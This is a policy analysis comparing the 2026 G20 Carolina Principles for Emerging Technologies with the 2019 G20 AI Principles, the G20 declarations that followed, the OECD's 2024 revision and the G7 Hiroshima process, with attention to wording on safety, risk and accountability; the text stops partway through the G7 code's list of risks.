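# The Carolina Principles compared with the 2019 G20 AI Principles, the G7 Hiroshima process and the AI summit declarations

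## What these texts are and how they can be compared

The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies are 24 policy aims that ministers from the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, agreed to in September 2026, following a proposal from the United States. By then, governments had been issuing joint statements on artificial intelligence (AI) for seven years, and several dealt at length with the duties of the people who build and run AI systems. This report examines what the new text adds to the older ones, what it drops and what it reverses, especially on safety, risk and accountability.

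The agreement came at the end of a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted jointly with the Department of Commerce. On 2 September, ministers released a six-pillar statement (the Chapel Hill statement) and reached consensus on the principles, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The statement covers AI directly and summarises the principles. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) follows a technology from research through commercialisation to adoption and never mentions AI by name. The principles are non-binding, so they create no legal duty. China and Russia backed them along with the other G20 members, according to Bloomberg's report in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*.

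### The G20, the G7 and the OECD

The G20 formally has 21 members: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The German Federal Ministry of Health, in *Group of Twenty*, describes it as an informal forum with no administration of its own. The presidency passes to a different member each year, so much depends on who holds it. The United States holds it in 2026 and the United Kingdom takes over in 2027.

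The Group of Seven (G7) is just as informal but much smaller. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G7's work on AI, the Hiroshima process, began in 2023 and produced guiding principles, a code of conduct and a reporting scheme for developers of advanced AI.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), by contrast, is based on a treaty and has a governing council, a permanent staff and 38 member countries, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*. It also supplies the G20 and the G7 with data, analysis and standards, which is how an OECD text on AI became the source of the G20 AI Principles in 2019.

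All seven G7 countries belong to both the OECD and the G20. Eleven of the G20's 19 member countries are in the OECD. The other eight (Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) belong to neither the OECD nor the G7. Five of these eight (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa) are OECD "Key Partners", which lets them join its policy discussions without membership.

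Countries outside the OECD can adhere to its AI principles, and Argentina and Brazil had done so by December 2023, according to the OECD's (2024) review of how governments had used them. That left six G20 countries, including China and India, that had supported the G20's version of the principles but had not adhered to the original. A G20 text matters because it presents the same wording to the United States, China, Russia and India. Such a broad membership also makes agreement hard. The Council on Foreign Relations lists rivalry between the United States and China and the split over the war in Ukraine among the strains on consensus.

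South Africa is a founding member of the G20, but President Donald Trump boycotted its summit in 2025 and then disinvited it from the American one in 2026, as Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) recounts. South Africa was absent when the leaders' representatives, known as sherpas, first met under the US presidency, and Poland attended as a guest, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *S'Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting*. The American list for the leaders' summit also leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Without South Africa, the G20 has 18 countries and two unions, which probably explains why Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by IANS (2026), spoke of having "all 20 countries agree". The ministers describe themselves more carefully as the ministers of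 the G20 "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

### Ranks of document

| Document | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that sign and ratify it | Binding on those states | Council of Europe convention on AI |
| OECD Recommendation | The OECD Council; non-members may adhere | None, but a political commitment | Recommendation on AI, 2019, revised 2024 |
| Leaders' declaration | Heads of state and government | None | G20 declaration, Osaka, 2019 |
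| Ministers' statement | Ministers for a particular field | None | Chapel Hill statement, 2026 |
| Annex | The ministers or leaders who attach it | That of the parent text | 2019 G20 AI Principles |
| Chair's statement | The presiding country | None | G20 digital ministers' meeting, Cape Town, 2025 |
| Company commitment | The companies that make it | None as such | Developers' pledges at the Seoul AI summit, 2024 |

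A treaty differs from other international texts because its parties intend to be legally bound. The US rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, requires this intention for any international agreement and excludes undertakings "merely of political or personal effect". The OECD's Decisions bind every member that did not abstain. Its Recommendations are not legally binding, but they carry "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them", according to the explanatory note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) (the OECD Recommendation).

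The 2019 G20 AI Principles are an annex to a long statement on trade and the digital economy that the ministers of the G20 (2019) issued in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019. The annex's standing depends on that statement, in which the ministers wrote that the principles were non-binding. The Carolina Principles are a separate document with their own preamble, which makes them easier to cite alone but no more binding.

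So far only G20 ministers, who rank below the leaders, have backed the Carolina Principles. In 2019 the leaders took up their ministers' AI principles within the month, at Osaka. The gap is longer in 2026 because the leaders don't meet until 14 and 15 December, in Miami, where the principles will go to them for formal adoption, according to The Star. Sherpas were still negotiating a draft declaration in early October, according to comments by Russia's representative, Denis Agafonov, reported in Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026).

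A presidency that cannot get every member to agree usually issues a chair's statement instead. The G20 finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, which finished the day before their colleagues' meeting in Chapel Hill, ended with one (U.S. Treasury, *G20 Chair's Statement*, 2026). MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted only part of it, objecting to passages on trade imbalances and debt. The previous year's digital ministers' meeting also ended with a chair's statement (G20, *Digital Economy Working Group*, 2025). Given that record, the consensus at Chapel Hill is an achievement, but the wording still needs close reading because a sentence that the United States, China, the EU and Russia can all accept may not commit any of them to much.

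### Why the verbs matter

Negotiators of non-binding texts argue over verbs because the verb determines how strongly each government commits itself. The United States reserves "shall" and "agree" for documents that create legal duties and prefers "should" or "intend to" in others. Non-binding verbs also vary considerably in strength.

In the opening sentence of the 2019 annex, the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1, most of which concern what AI actors should do, and "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2, which are for governments. (AI actors are the OECD's term for organisations and people who play an active role in an AI system's life, including those who deploy or operate it.) The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (decision 55/488, adopted on 7 September 2001) describes the two expressions in its title as neutral terms that "constitute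 neither approval nor disapproval". The decision does not govern the G20, but the same foreign ministries staff both bodies, and the contrast with "supports" in the same sentence would make little sense otherwise. So in 2019 the G20 approved of the principles but stayed neutral on the recommendations to governments.

"Acknowledge" is harder to classify. The Chapel Hill statement (G20, 2026) uses it for the G20's earlier work on AI, including the 2019 G20 AI Principles. Acknowledging the principles means accepting that they exist and are part of the G20's record, without renewing support for them as "reaffirm" would have done.

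Each of the three parts of the Carolina Principles begins "We aim to", which states a goal without promising to reach it. "Seek to", which introduces the workforce goals in the Chapel Hill statement, is about as weak. "Commit to" is stronger, but it matters who is committing. In 2019, G20 ministers declared themselves "committed to a human-centered approach to AI". In the annex they also wrote that AI actors "should commit to transparency", which recommends a commitment for others to make.

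Qualifiers weaken the verbs further. Four of the 24 Carolina aims contain "where appropriate", and their preamble has a general clause on applying the principles "in a flexible manner". The 2019 text has a similar qualifier, "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art".

Even well-informed writers get these distinctions wrong. The OECD described G20 leaders as "welcoming" the 2019 G20 AI Principles in the background note to its Recommendation, but wrote in its 2024 review that they "endorsed" them. Bloomberg reported that countries had agreed to "adopt" the Carolina Principles, but the ministers used the verb "support".

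### How a non-binding text can have effect

A United Nations paper on agreements of this kind states that they can have legal effects without being binding. This happens most plainly when a binding law copies their wording. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, which is roughly a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to the OECD's 2024 review, the European Union then used that definition in its AI Act, and the Council of Europe used it in its AI convention. A definition from a non-binding text therefore now helps determine who a binding law covers.

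Governments can also cite such a text in trade talks. In the Chapel Hill statement, ministers "seek to identify and address unnecessary market access barriers", and their examples include needless requirements to store data inside a country. The Star reports that the Trump administration has been pressing the European Union, through tariffs and other measures, to ease its digital rules. An American negotiator could now point to language the European side has accepted, and a European negotiator could point to the same document's clauses on national sovereignty and "applicable legal frameworks".

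The OECD also keeps a database of national AI policies and sorts them by its own principles. In January 2024 it held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 of the 46 adhering countries had a national AI strategy. The OECD concluded that governments were implementing the Recommendation. This is weaker evidence than the copied definition, because governments report the entries themselves, and a country that funds AI research would probably have done so without an OECD principle in favour of it. Still, a government that expects to fill in the survey twice a year has some reason to keep the principles in mind.

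### Five questions to ask of each text

The statements since 2019 differ in length, formal status and purpose, and searching for shared phrases would miss most of their differences. This report therefore compares them using the same five questions.

1. What does it cover? The 2019 G20 AI Principles concern AI alone, while the Carolina Principles take in every emerging technology. The declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) are about AI too, and the early ones deal especially with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.
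2. Whom do its makers address? It may be governments, AI actors in general, or only the developers of advanced models.
3. What do they want done? Publishing information about a system is a different request from funding research, and a vague request differs from one that an outsider could check.
4. How do they treat risk? They may see it as something for developers to reduce, as a matter for regulators, or as a cost to weigh against the cost of delay.
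5. What follow-up do they provide? Under the OECD Recommendation a committee must report to the Council within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that. The Carolina Principles have no reporting clause, and the G20 has no staff to carry one out.

The comparison should rely first on the documents themselves, with the sponsors' remarks and press coverage kept separate. For example, the Star reported that the Carolina Principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but none of the 24 aims contains that request. The closest aim is to apply existing sector-specific regulation (rules from the authority for a field such as medicine or finance) "where appropriate".

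### Safety, security, risk and accountability

The OECD Recommendation opens by defining five terms, but none of these four words is among them. The Carolina Principles define no terms at all, so the meaning of the four words has to be inferred from how they are used.

The 2019 text says AI systems should work properly and "not pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. Safety here concerns harm that a system does to people, while security mostly concerns harm that people do to a system or its data. The 2019 ministers wrote of closing "security gaps and vulnerabilities". The two overlap when an attacker turns a system against its users, and since 2024 the OECD has used the phrase "safety and/or security risks". The Carolina Principles often use "secure", usually near "trustworthy", but never use "safe" or "safety".

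Risk is the broadest of the four terms. The 2019 annex gives privacy, digital security, safety and bias as examples, and the OECD's 2024 revision adds human rights, labour rights and intellectual property. In the Chapel Hill statement, ministers favour "risk-based approaches", which make rules stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. The Carolina Principles mention "appropriate risk management" in relation to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a company may test a product with some rules relaxed.

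The texts differ over who is accountable. Under the 2019 G20 AI Principles, AI actors are accountable for "the proper functioning of AI systems". The Carolina Principles use the word "accountability" only once, when discussing how governments award research grants.

### Silence is not repeal

Such gaps do not show that the G20 has abandoned safety or accountability in AI. The OECD publishes a list showing which of its instruments are in force and which it has abrogated, and its AI Recommendation is current. The G20 has no permanent office to keep such a list, but its ministers acknowledged the 2019 G20 AI Principles by name on the same day that they supported the Carolina Principles, and neither Chapel Hill document withdraws the 2019 principles.

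Omissions can still be informative. Some follow from scope, since a text about all emerging technologies has less reason to discuss the traceability of AI decisions than a text about AI. Others may reflect what the American hosts wanted or what 20 delegations could not settle in time, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone. The older commitments remain in place. For example, the United States, as an OECD member, still adheres to a Recommendation under which people should be able to override, repair or shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm.

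## The 2019 G20 AI Principles and the G20 statements that followed, 2019 to 2025

The OECD Council adopted its Recommendation on AI in Paris on 22 May 2019. Eighteen days later, G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba attached a version of it to their statement as the G20 AI Principles. G20 leaders reaffirmed those principles in 2023, 2024 and 2025 without amending them, so the 2019 text is the natural baseline for judging the Carolina Principles. Most of the first half of the 2019 text concerns the duties of people who build and run AI systems. The second half is for governments and already favoured experimenting with new technology and reviewing existing rules.

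### From Paris to Tsukuba

All 36 OECD members at the time adopted the Recommendation, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society had guided the work, according to the OECD's press release (2019).

The United States was one of the 42, which surprised some observers because President Donald Trump had been withdrawing from other international agreements. National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019) cites an unnamed OECD official, who said the US government wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology. The official said it also worried that Europe had been setting the world's rules since passing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The OECD's history gave some basis for that worry. The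 European Union had regarded the OECD's non-binding 1980 privacy guidelines as groundwork for the GDPR, so a government that stayed out of the AI talks might later have faced foreign laws based on principles it had not helped write.

American officials helped to draft the text. Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economic policy division, told National Observer that the United States had "been making compromises with the other countries and stakeholders" throughout the talks. OECD staff had an interest in presenting the talks as harmonious, but the Trump administration also described itself as a willing co-author.

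The most prominent advocate of the OECD's AI principles was Michael Kratsios, then Trump's technology adviser. Fortune (2019) dismissed the principles as "mostly fluffy stuff" but saw American support for them as a sign of his influence. The magazine noted that the White House had recently declined to back the Christchurch Call, an international pledge against online extremism. Kratsios had joined the administration in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer and became chief technology officer in 2019. He went to the data company Scale AI after Trump left office and now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (2025). That office co-hosted the Chapel Hill meeting, and Kratsios also promoted the Carolina Principles.

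In his Paris speech, Kratsios said the Recommendation called for "flexible, light touch policy environments". He warned against "a rush to impose onerous and duplicative regulations", which he thought would give an advantage to authoritarian governments, and against "speculating too much on perceived harms that have not come to fruition". A copy of the speech is in LittleSis' *Referenced in g7 oecd talk Executive Order 13859*, an entry in a public database about powerful people. Kratsios spoke of unveiling the Recommendation "tomorrow", which puts the speech on 21 May, although the White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews* page dates it to the 22nd.

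The phrase "light touch" was Kratsios's own description and does not appear in the version that the G20 published. His summary of the document emphasized research, open data, training and public trust, but left out transparency and accountability, two of its five principles. Alexander (2019) listed both in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, written on behalf of the Department of Commerce's telecommunications agency, though she too described the OECD as a place where the United States could "promote a pro-innovation agenda". So the first Trump administration supported the whole Recommendation but publicly emphasized some parts more than others.

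The next step was to reach countries outside the OECD. "Our ambition goes far beyond our membership," Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told National Observer. Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019 and put the text before G20 ministers within weeks. China was the most important addition. *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI*, MIT Technology Review's report from Paris, had pointed out that the OECD excludes China and that the principles seemed at odds with China's use of AI for surveillance. Yet in June, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia joined the other G20 members in supporting a text under which AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Negotiators usually fight over such words. They may have survived because the G20 governments took the commitment seriously, or equally because none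 of them expected to be held to it.

The G20 (2019) annex credits the OECD in a footnote but leaves out the definitions that open the OECD text, including the definition of "AI actors". Countries outside the OECD therefore supported duties for a group that the annex does not define.

### The five principles

Section 1 of the annex contains five principles, and the word "should" governs all of them.

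The principle of **inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being** applies to "stakeholders" in general, who should "proactively engage in responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" so that people and the planet benefit. The ministers gave examples such as helping people to be more creative, including underrepresented groups, narrowing gender and income gaps, and protecting nature. The principle states a broad aim, and it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly breach it.

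**Human-centred values and fairness.** AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout a system's life. The ministers counted privacy, equality, social justice and internationally recognised labour rights among those values. AI actors should protect them with safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", which roughly means that a person can still make the decision.

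Under the principle of **transparency and explainability**, AI actors should disclose information that gives the public a general understanding of AI systems and lets people know when they are dealing with one, including at work. The disclosures should also enable people affected by a system to understand the outcome, and give those it harms plain information about the factors and logic behind the outcome so that they can challenge it. If a bank's system turns down a loan, for example, the applicant should learn that a machine was involved and find out enough about the reasons to dispute them. This principle is the most concrete of the five and comes closest to giving individuals something they could demand.

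Under the G20 principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lives and pose no "unreasonable safety risk", even when people misuse them in foreseeable ways. This wording allows for some risk. AI actors should ensure traceability by keeping track of the data, processes and decisions behind a system so that someone can later analyse what it did. They should also apply "a systematic risk management approach" to each phase of the system's life "on a continuous basis", so testing a model only once before release would not be enough.

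**Accountability.** AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles. The annex does not specify to whom they are accountable.

In four of the five principles, what AI actors should do depends on the context and on the "state of art", meaning what is technically possible at the time, though the wording varies slightly. A company could cite this qualifier to explain why it cannot give reasons for a neural network's decision. But an excuse that was fair in 2019 becomes weaker as methods for testing and explaining systems improve.

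Section 1 consistently treats risk as something for AI actors to find and reduce. The ministers did not weigh it against the drawbacks of delaying a product. They also did not single out the most powerful models, so a small firm with a hiring tool has the same duties, adjusted for role and context, as a company training the largest systems.

### The five recommendations to governments

In Section 2 the responsibility shifts to governments.

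Under the recommendation on research, governments should "consider" long-term public investment and encourage private investment in work on technical problems and on the social, legal and ethical questions that AI raises. The same applies to investment in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy. Under the recommendation on a digital ecosystem, governments should foster access to the infrastructure AI needs and consider ways of sharing data safely and fairly, such as data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of others.

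The labour recommendation is more detailed than either. Governments should take steps "to ensure a fair transition for workers as AI is deployed", and the ministers mentioned training throughout working life, support for people who lose their jobs, and social dialogue, which normally means talks among governments, employers and unions. They also wanted governments to aim to distribute the benefits of AI broadly and fairly. On international co-operation, the ministers favoured global technical standards developed by consensus among many parties. They also favoured comparable measures of AI research and deployment, with evidence on whether countries are carrying out the principles, a task the OECD took up with its database of national policies.

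The remaining recommendation, 2.3, matters most for the comparison with 2026. It is on "an enabling policy environment for AI" and has two parts.

The first is about speed. Governments should support "an agile transition" from research and development to deployment and operation. To help, they should consider experimentation in "a controlled environment", which describes a regulatory sandbox without using the term. The ministers wrote of both testing AI systems there and scaling them up, so the experiments are meant to lead to wider release.

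The second part says governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate, their policy and regulatory frameworks" for AI to encourage innovation and competition. "Adapt" could mean adding rules as well as removing them, though the stated purpose suggests removing them or at least making them less restrictive. But both parts of the recommendation are about "trustworthy AI", which, read with Section 1, means that governments should speed up AI that is already safe, transparent and accountable. Reading recommendation 2.3 on its own, as Kratsios nearly did in Paris, makes the Principles seem more deregulatory than they are.

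The G20 ministers went further in a separate section on governance in the main body of the Tsukuba statement, where they promised to "strive for innovation-friendly policies" and to "look to remove barriers to innovation accordingly". They mentioned regulatory sandboxes and wrote that policies would have to do more for innovation than earlier ones had if countries were to get the full benefit of new technology. They added the condition that governance should become more innovative "while not losing legal certainty". The section covers digital technology in general, but its short passage on emerging technologies already dealt with much the same subject in 2019 as the Carolina Principles.

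### What Riyadh changed in 2020

In Tsukuba, the G20 supported Section 1 of the annex, which covers the duties of AI actors, but only took note of Section 2, which includes the recommendation that governments make room for innovation. The surviving documents do not give a reason. Perhaps some governments were more willing to approve standards for companies than advice on their own laws.

That changed a year later, under Saudi Arabia's presidency. In their declaration of 22 July 2020, the digital ministers of the G20 (2020) wrote that they "support the G20 AI Principles", explicitly including both sections. They also each committed to "advance the G20 AI Principles, in accordance with national priorities."

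Section 2 thus gained the same status as Section 1. "We each commit" is about the firmest wording in the G20's record on AI, since it applies to every member separately and concerns the governments' own action. The second half of the sentence greatly weakens the commitment, because a government can decide that transparency is not a national priority this year. As a first step, the ministers noted a list of examples of national policies on research, skills, innovation and trustworthiness.

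By July 2020, during the first Trump administration, the G20's digital ministers had supported every part of the 2019 text, including recommendation 2.3.

The summits in Riyadh, Rome and Bali made no major changes to AI policy and, according to Stal (2024) in *AI and the G20*, "reinforced existing commitments". Stal also writes that India and South Africa boycotted the Osaka Track "and its associated principles" over digital sovereignty. The Osaka Track, a Japanese initiative on data flows and electronic commerce, is separate from the AI principles, which both countries later reaffirmed at summits they hosted.

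### The OECD revises its text in 2024

The OECD revised its Recommendation in May 2024. *Evolving with innovation*, by OECD staff, explains that general-purpose and generative AI had raised problems that the original did not cover well, including synthetic content that spreads false information. By the time of the revision, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles.

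*The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) compares the old and new wording. Several of the changes relate to safety and accountability.

- **Override, repair and decommissioning.** AI actors should have mechanisms to override a system, repair it or take it out of service if it risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The 2019 version had only the general requirement that systems be robust, secure and safe, and the reference to human determination.
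- **Information integrity.** The revised text deals with misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, and it calls for mechanisms to strengthen the integrity of information. Both passages come with a reminder about freedom of expression.
- **Misuse.** The safeguards for human rights and democratic values now extend to uses outside a system's intended purpose and to misuse, whether deliberate or not. "Human agency and oversight" replaced "human determination".
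- **Risk management.** The OECD moved traceability and risk management from the principle on safety to the one on accountability. It also asked different AI actors to cooperate on risk and added labour rights and intellectual property to the examples.

The move between principles has a practical meaning. Risk management was part of making a system safe in 2019, but since 2024 it has been part of what an AI actor must answer for. Giardini and Fritz had been using the principles to sort 74 kinds of regulatory requirement in national AI rules. After the revision they had to move risk assessment, disclosure and monitoring to accountability, which then covered 32 percent of all the requirements they tracked.

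The same principle in the revised Recommendation now calls on AI actors to adopt "responsible business conduct". This is an established OECD term for governments' expectation that companies look for harm connected with their operations and suppliers, try to prevent it and help put it right. Adding it ties AI to standards the OECD had already developed for mining, clothing and other industries.

The G20's leaders never took up any of the OECD's changes. Their first declaration after the revision, issued six months later in Rio de Janeiro, reaffirmed "the G20 AI principles" without mentioning the new OECD text (G20, 2024). The AI paragraphs of the next declaration, from Johannesburg, do not mention it either. In 2026, the Chapel Hill ministers acknowledged the principles and identified them by their 2019 date.

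Some of the same concerns reached the G20 separately. Its digital ministers, who are responsible for AI, had "integrity of information online" on their agenda in Maceió in September 2024 (G20, 2024). The leaders in Rio said AI had greatly increased the speed, scale and reach of misinformation, but they called for "transparency and responsibility" from digital platforms, whereas the OECD had written a duty for AI actors. The closest G20 wording on control over AI systems is "appropriate human oversight", which entered the leaders' declarations in 2023 and so cannot come from the OECD revision. The AI paragraphs of the 2023 and Rio declarations do not mention responsible business conduct.

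Two versions of the principles are now in circulation. The United States, Japan and the European members of the G20 have political commitments under the OECD's 2024 wording. China and India had not adhered to the OECD's text by the end of 2023, and the G20 version they support does not mention the ability to shut a system down.

### New Delhi, Rio and Johannesburg

The New Delhi leaders' declaration of September 2023 gave AI its own section, titled "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All". Chatbots had made generative AI familiar to the public over the previous year. The G20 leaders promised to use AI for the public good "while protecting people's rights and safety". They listed issues that "must be addressed" for AI to be responsible, including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight and privacy.

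"Must" is an unusually strong word for the G20, but the leaders did not specify whether companies, national regulators or an international body should deal with the issues on the 2023 list. The 2019 annex had a shorter list, but it made AI actors responsible for transparency, safety and accountability.

In the New Delhi text, the leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the "G20 AI Principles (2019)" and promised to promote responsible AI for the United Nations' development goals. They also said they would "pursue a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that maximises the benefits of AI and "takes into account the risks".

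The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), from a team based at the University of Toronto, gave all 20 members the top score on AI. The team was scoring a promise to work together on cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". A government could probably keep that promise by attending meetings, and there were many on AI in those years. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether any member made its companies more transparent or its AI systems safer.

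In Rio the leaders repeated most of the New Delhi paragraph with small changes. They replaced "responsible" AI development with "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and added data governance to the list of issues. They also recognised a role for the United Nations and reaffirmed a second set of standards, the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency.

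The leaders also edited the sentence on regulation. They would now "seek to promote" a pro-innovation approach, which is weaker than "pursue". But the approach was now one "that will limit risks", which is stronger than taking risks into account, because a government can take a risk into account and then accept it. At Rio, the leaders therefore kept the New Delhi slogan and put somewhat more weight on precaution.

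The declaration also reflects Brazil's wider agenda of reducing inequality. The leaders called for help for developing countries that want to build AI capacity. They asked companies to consult their employees when introducing new technology, and welcomed their labour ministers' decision to draw up guidelines for the safe use of AI at work. They also called for more discussion of AI's effects on copyright holders. None of this conflicts with the 2019 principles, and the passages on workers develop the labour recommendation in Section 2.

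At Johannesburg in November 2025, the emphasis moved again, towards access. The G20 leaders (2025) reaffirmed the AI principles, recalled the two previous declarations, and repeated the Rio list of issues, including accountability, safety and human oversight, almost word for word. Most of the new material concerned Africa. The leaders welcomed a voluntary AI for Africa Initiative between the G20 and the African Union, and encouraged access to computing power, training and high-quality data on the continent. They also encouraged "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", meaning AI systems that African countries develop and control. The AI section no longer mentions the UNESCO Recommendation on ethics, although the leaders noted a UNESCO facility that helps countries write their AI policies.

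### How old the "pro-innovation" language is

Stal treats New Delhi as a turning point that brought "a fresh wind of change" after several quiet years. This seems right for the phrase "pro-innovation", which the leaders adopted under an Indian presidency while Joe Biden was the American president. The wording of successive texts shows that the idea behind the phrase is older.

| Text | On innovation and rules | On risk or limits |
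|---|---|---|
| G20 ministers' statement, Tsukuba, 2019 | "innovation-friendly policies"; "look to remove barriers to innovation" | "while not losing legal certainty" |
| G20 annex, recommendation 2.3, 2019 | Review rules "to encourage innovation and competition" | For "trustworthy AI", with tests in a controlled setting |
| G20 digital ministers, Riyadh, 2020 | Support for all of Section 2, including 2.3 | Possible effects on security, critical systems and human rights |
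| G20 leaders, New Delhi, 2023 | "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" | "takes into account the risks" |
| G20 leaders, Rio, 2024 | "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" | "will limit risks" |
| G20 leaders, Johannesburg, 2025 | No such wording in the AI section, which recalls New Delhi and Rio | "mitigate risks" |

The G20 already supported removing barriers to innovation in 2019, and by 2023 its leaders were calling this approach pro-innovation. Pro-innovation regulation is therefore not an American invention of 2026. However, Kratsios could reasonably have claimed some credit for the earlier language, since the United States helped to draft the OECD text from which recommendation 2.3 came.

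The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, because the leaders' declarations never use "pro-innovation" alone. The New Delhi and Rio declarations both mention risk in the same sentence, and the list that includes safety, accountability and human oversight is in the same paragraph. The phrase was also a compromise from the start. The slash in "regulatory/governance" allows governments to say they are following the approach whether they regulate AI by law, as the European Union does, or prefer voluntary measures.

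The 2025 Johannesburg declaration fits the pattern less well. It made no new commitment to a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation, though it indirectly reaffirmed the earlier one by recalling the New Delhi and Rio declarations. The omission is not enough to show a retreat, because the South African presidency was more concerned with access to AI than with regulation, and the United States, the government most likely to insist on the phrase, did not attend.

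### A declaration without the United States

Trump refused to send officials to Johannesburg, citing allegations that South Africa persecutes its white minority. Cyprus Mail's *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott opposition* (2025) describes those allegations as "widely discredited". The other members' envoys drafted the declaration without American involvement, which a White House official called "shameful".

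*G20 summit in South Africa ends with glaring U.S. absence* (Imray, Magome and Gumede, 2025) reports that the leaders adopted the declaration on the first day of the summit instead of the last. China, Russia, Japan, Canada and the main European members supported it. Argentina, whose president also stayed away, said it opposed the text. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, defended going ahead, telling the national broadcaster that "those of us who are here have decided".

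According to press reports, the American objections concerned climate change, debt and the host's focus on inequality. Neither report mentions a dispute over AI. The AI section mostly repeats language that the United States had accepted in New Delhi and Rio, so the boycott is poor evidence that Washington had turned against the 2019 principles. The boycott does affect the text's standing, because the most recent leaders' declaration to reaffirm those principles lacks American support. The last reaffirmation with American support is the Rio declaration, from the final months of the Biden administration.

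The quarrel continued over the ceremony for handing over the G20 presidency. The White House offered to send an embassy official, but South Africa refused to let President Cyril Ramaphosa hand over to someone so junior. The two governments settled on a handover between junior foreign ministry officials the week after the summit, according to the G20 Research Group. The United States then took charge of the G20's agenda for 2026, including its work on AI.

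## The G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 to 2026: conduct asked of AI developers

In 2023 the G7 went beyond the 2019 principles by addressing the makers of the largest AI models separately. Its leaders set up the Hiroshima process at their summit in Japan in May, and by the end of October they had produced eleven guiding principles and a longer code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a scheme in which companies report publicly on how they manage the risks covered by the code.

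### Why the G7 turned to developers

According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), earlier G7 texts on AI mentioned risks but focused mostly on benefits. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by the following May its chief executive was testifying to the US Congress and warning of human extinction. When G7 leaders welcomed the new principles and code on 30 October 2023, they singled out "foundation models and generative AI" (*Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023). A foundation model is a large model that other companies adapt for many purposes, so one flaw can appear in thousands of products whose makers had no part in training the model. The original developer is usually best placed to find and fix the flaw, which is a good reason to address developers directly.

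Governments were also in a hurry. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on the day of the G7 announcement, the first AI safety summit opened in Britain two days later, and the European Union had not yet passed its AI Act, as Forrester's *The G7 AI Guidelines* noted that week. The G7 leaders presented the principles as a stopgap, asking organisations to follow them "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

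Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading AI companies had already made to the White House. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by the developer Inflection AI, praised the code for extending such commitments beyond the United States. The G7 was therefore partly asking leading developers to do what they had already said they would, which helps to explain why companies supported the code so readily.

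The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* builds on the OECD Recommendation and gives each of its eleven principles a paragraph or two. The longer *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, also from the G7, repeats the eleven headings as "actions" and adds detail. Neither sets a technical threshold for an "advanced" system. A third G7 text, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, applies the principles more widely, allowing for each actor's capacity and role. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the G7's digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December 2023.

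### From principle to practice

Action 1, on finding and reducing risks, is the longest action in the code and the best example of a principle turned into a practice. In the guiding principles, the G7 called for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The G7 also kept the 2019 request for traceability.

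In the code the G7 added where and when to test: in secure environments and at several checkpoints, especially before release. Developers should document the work and keep the documents up to date. They should also pay attention to seven kinds of risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
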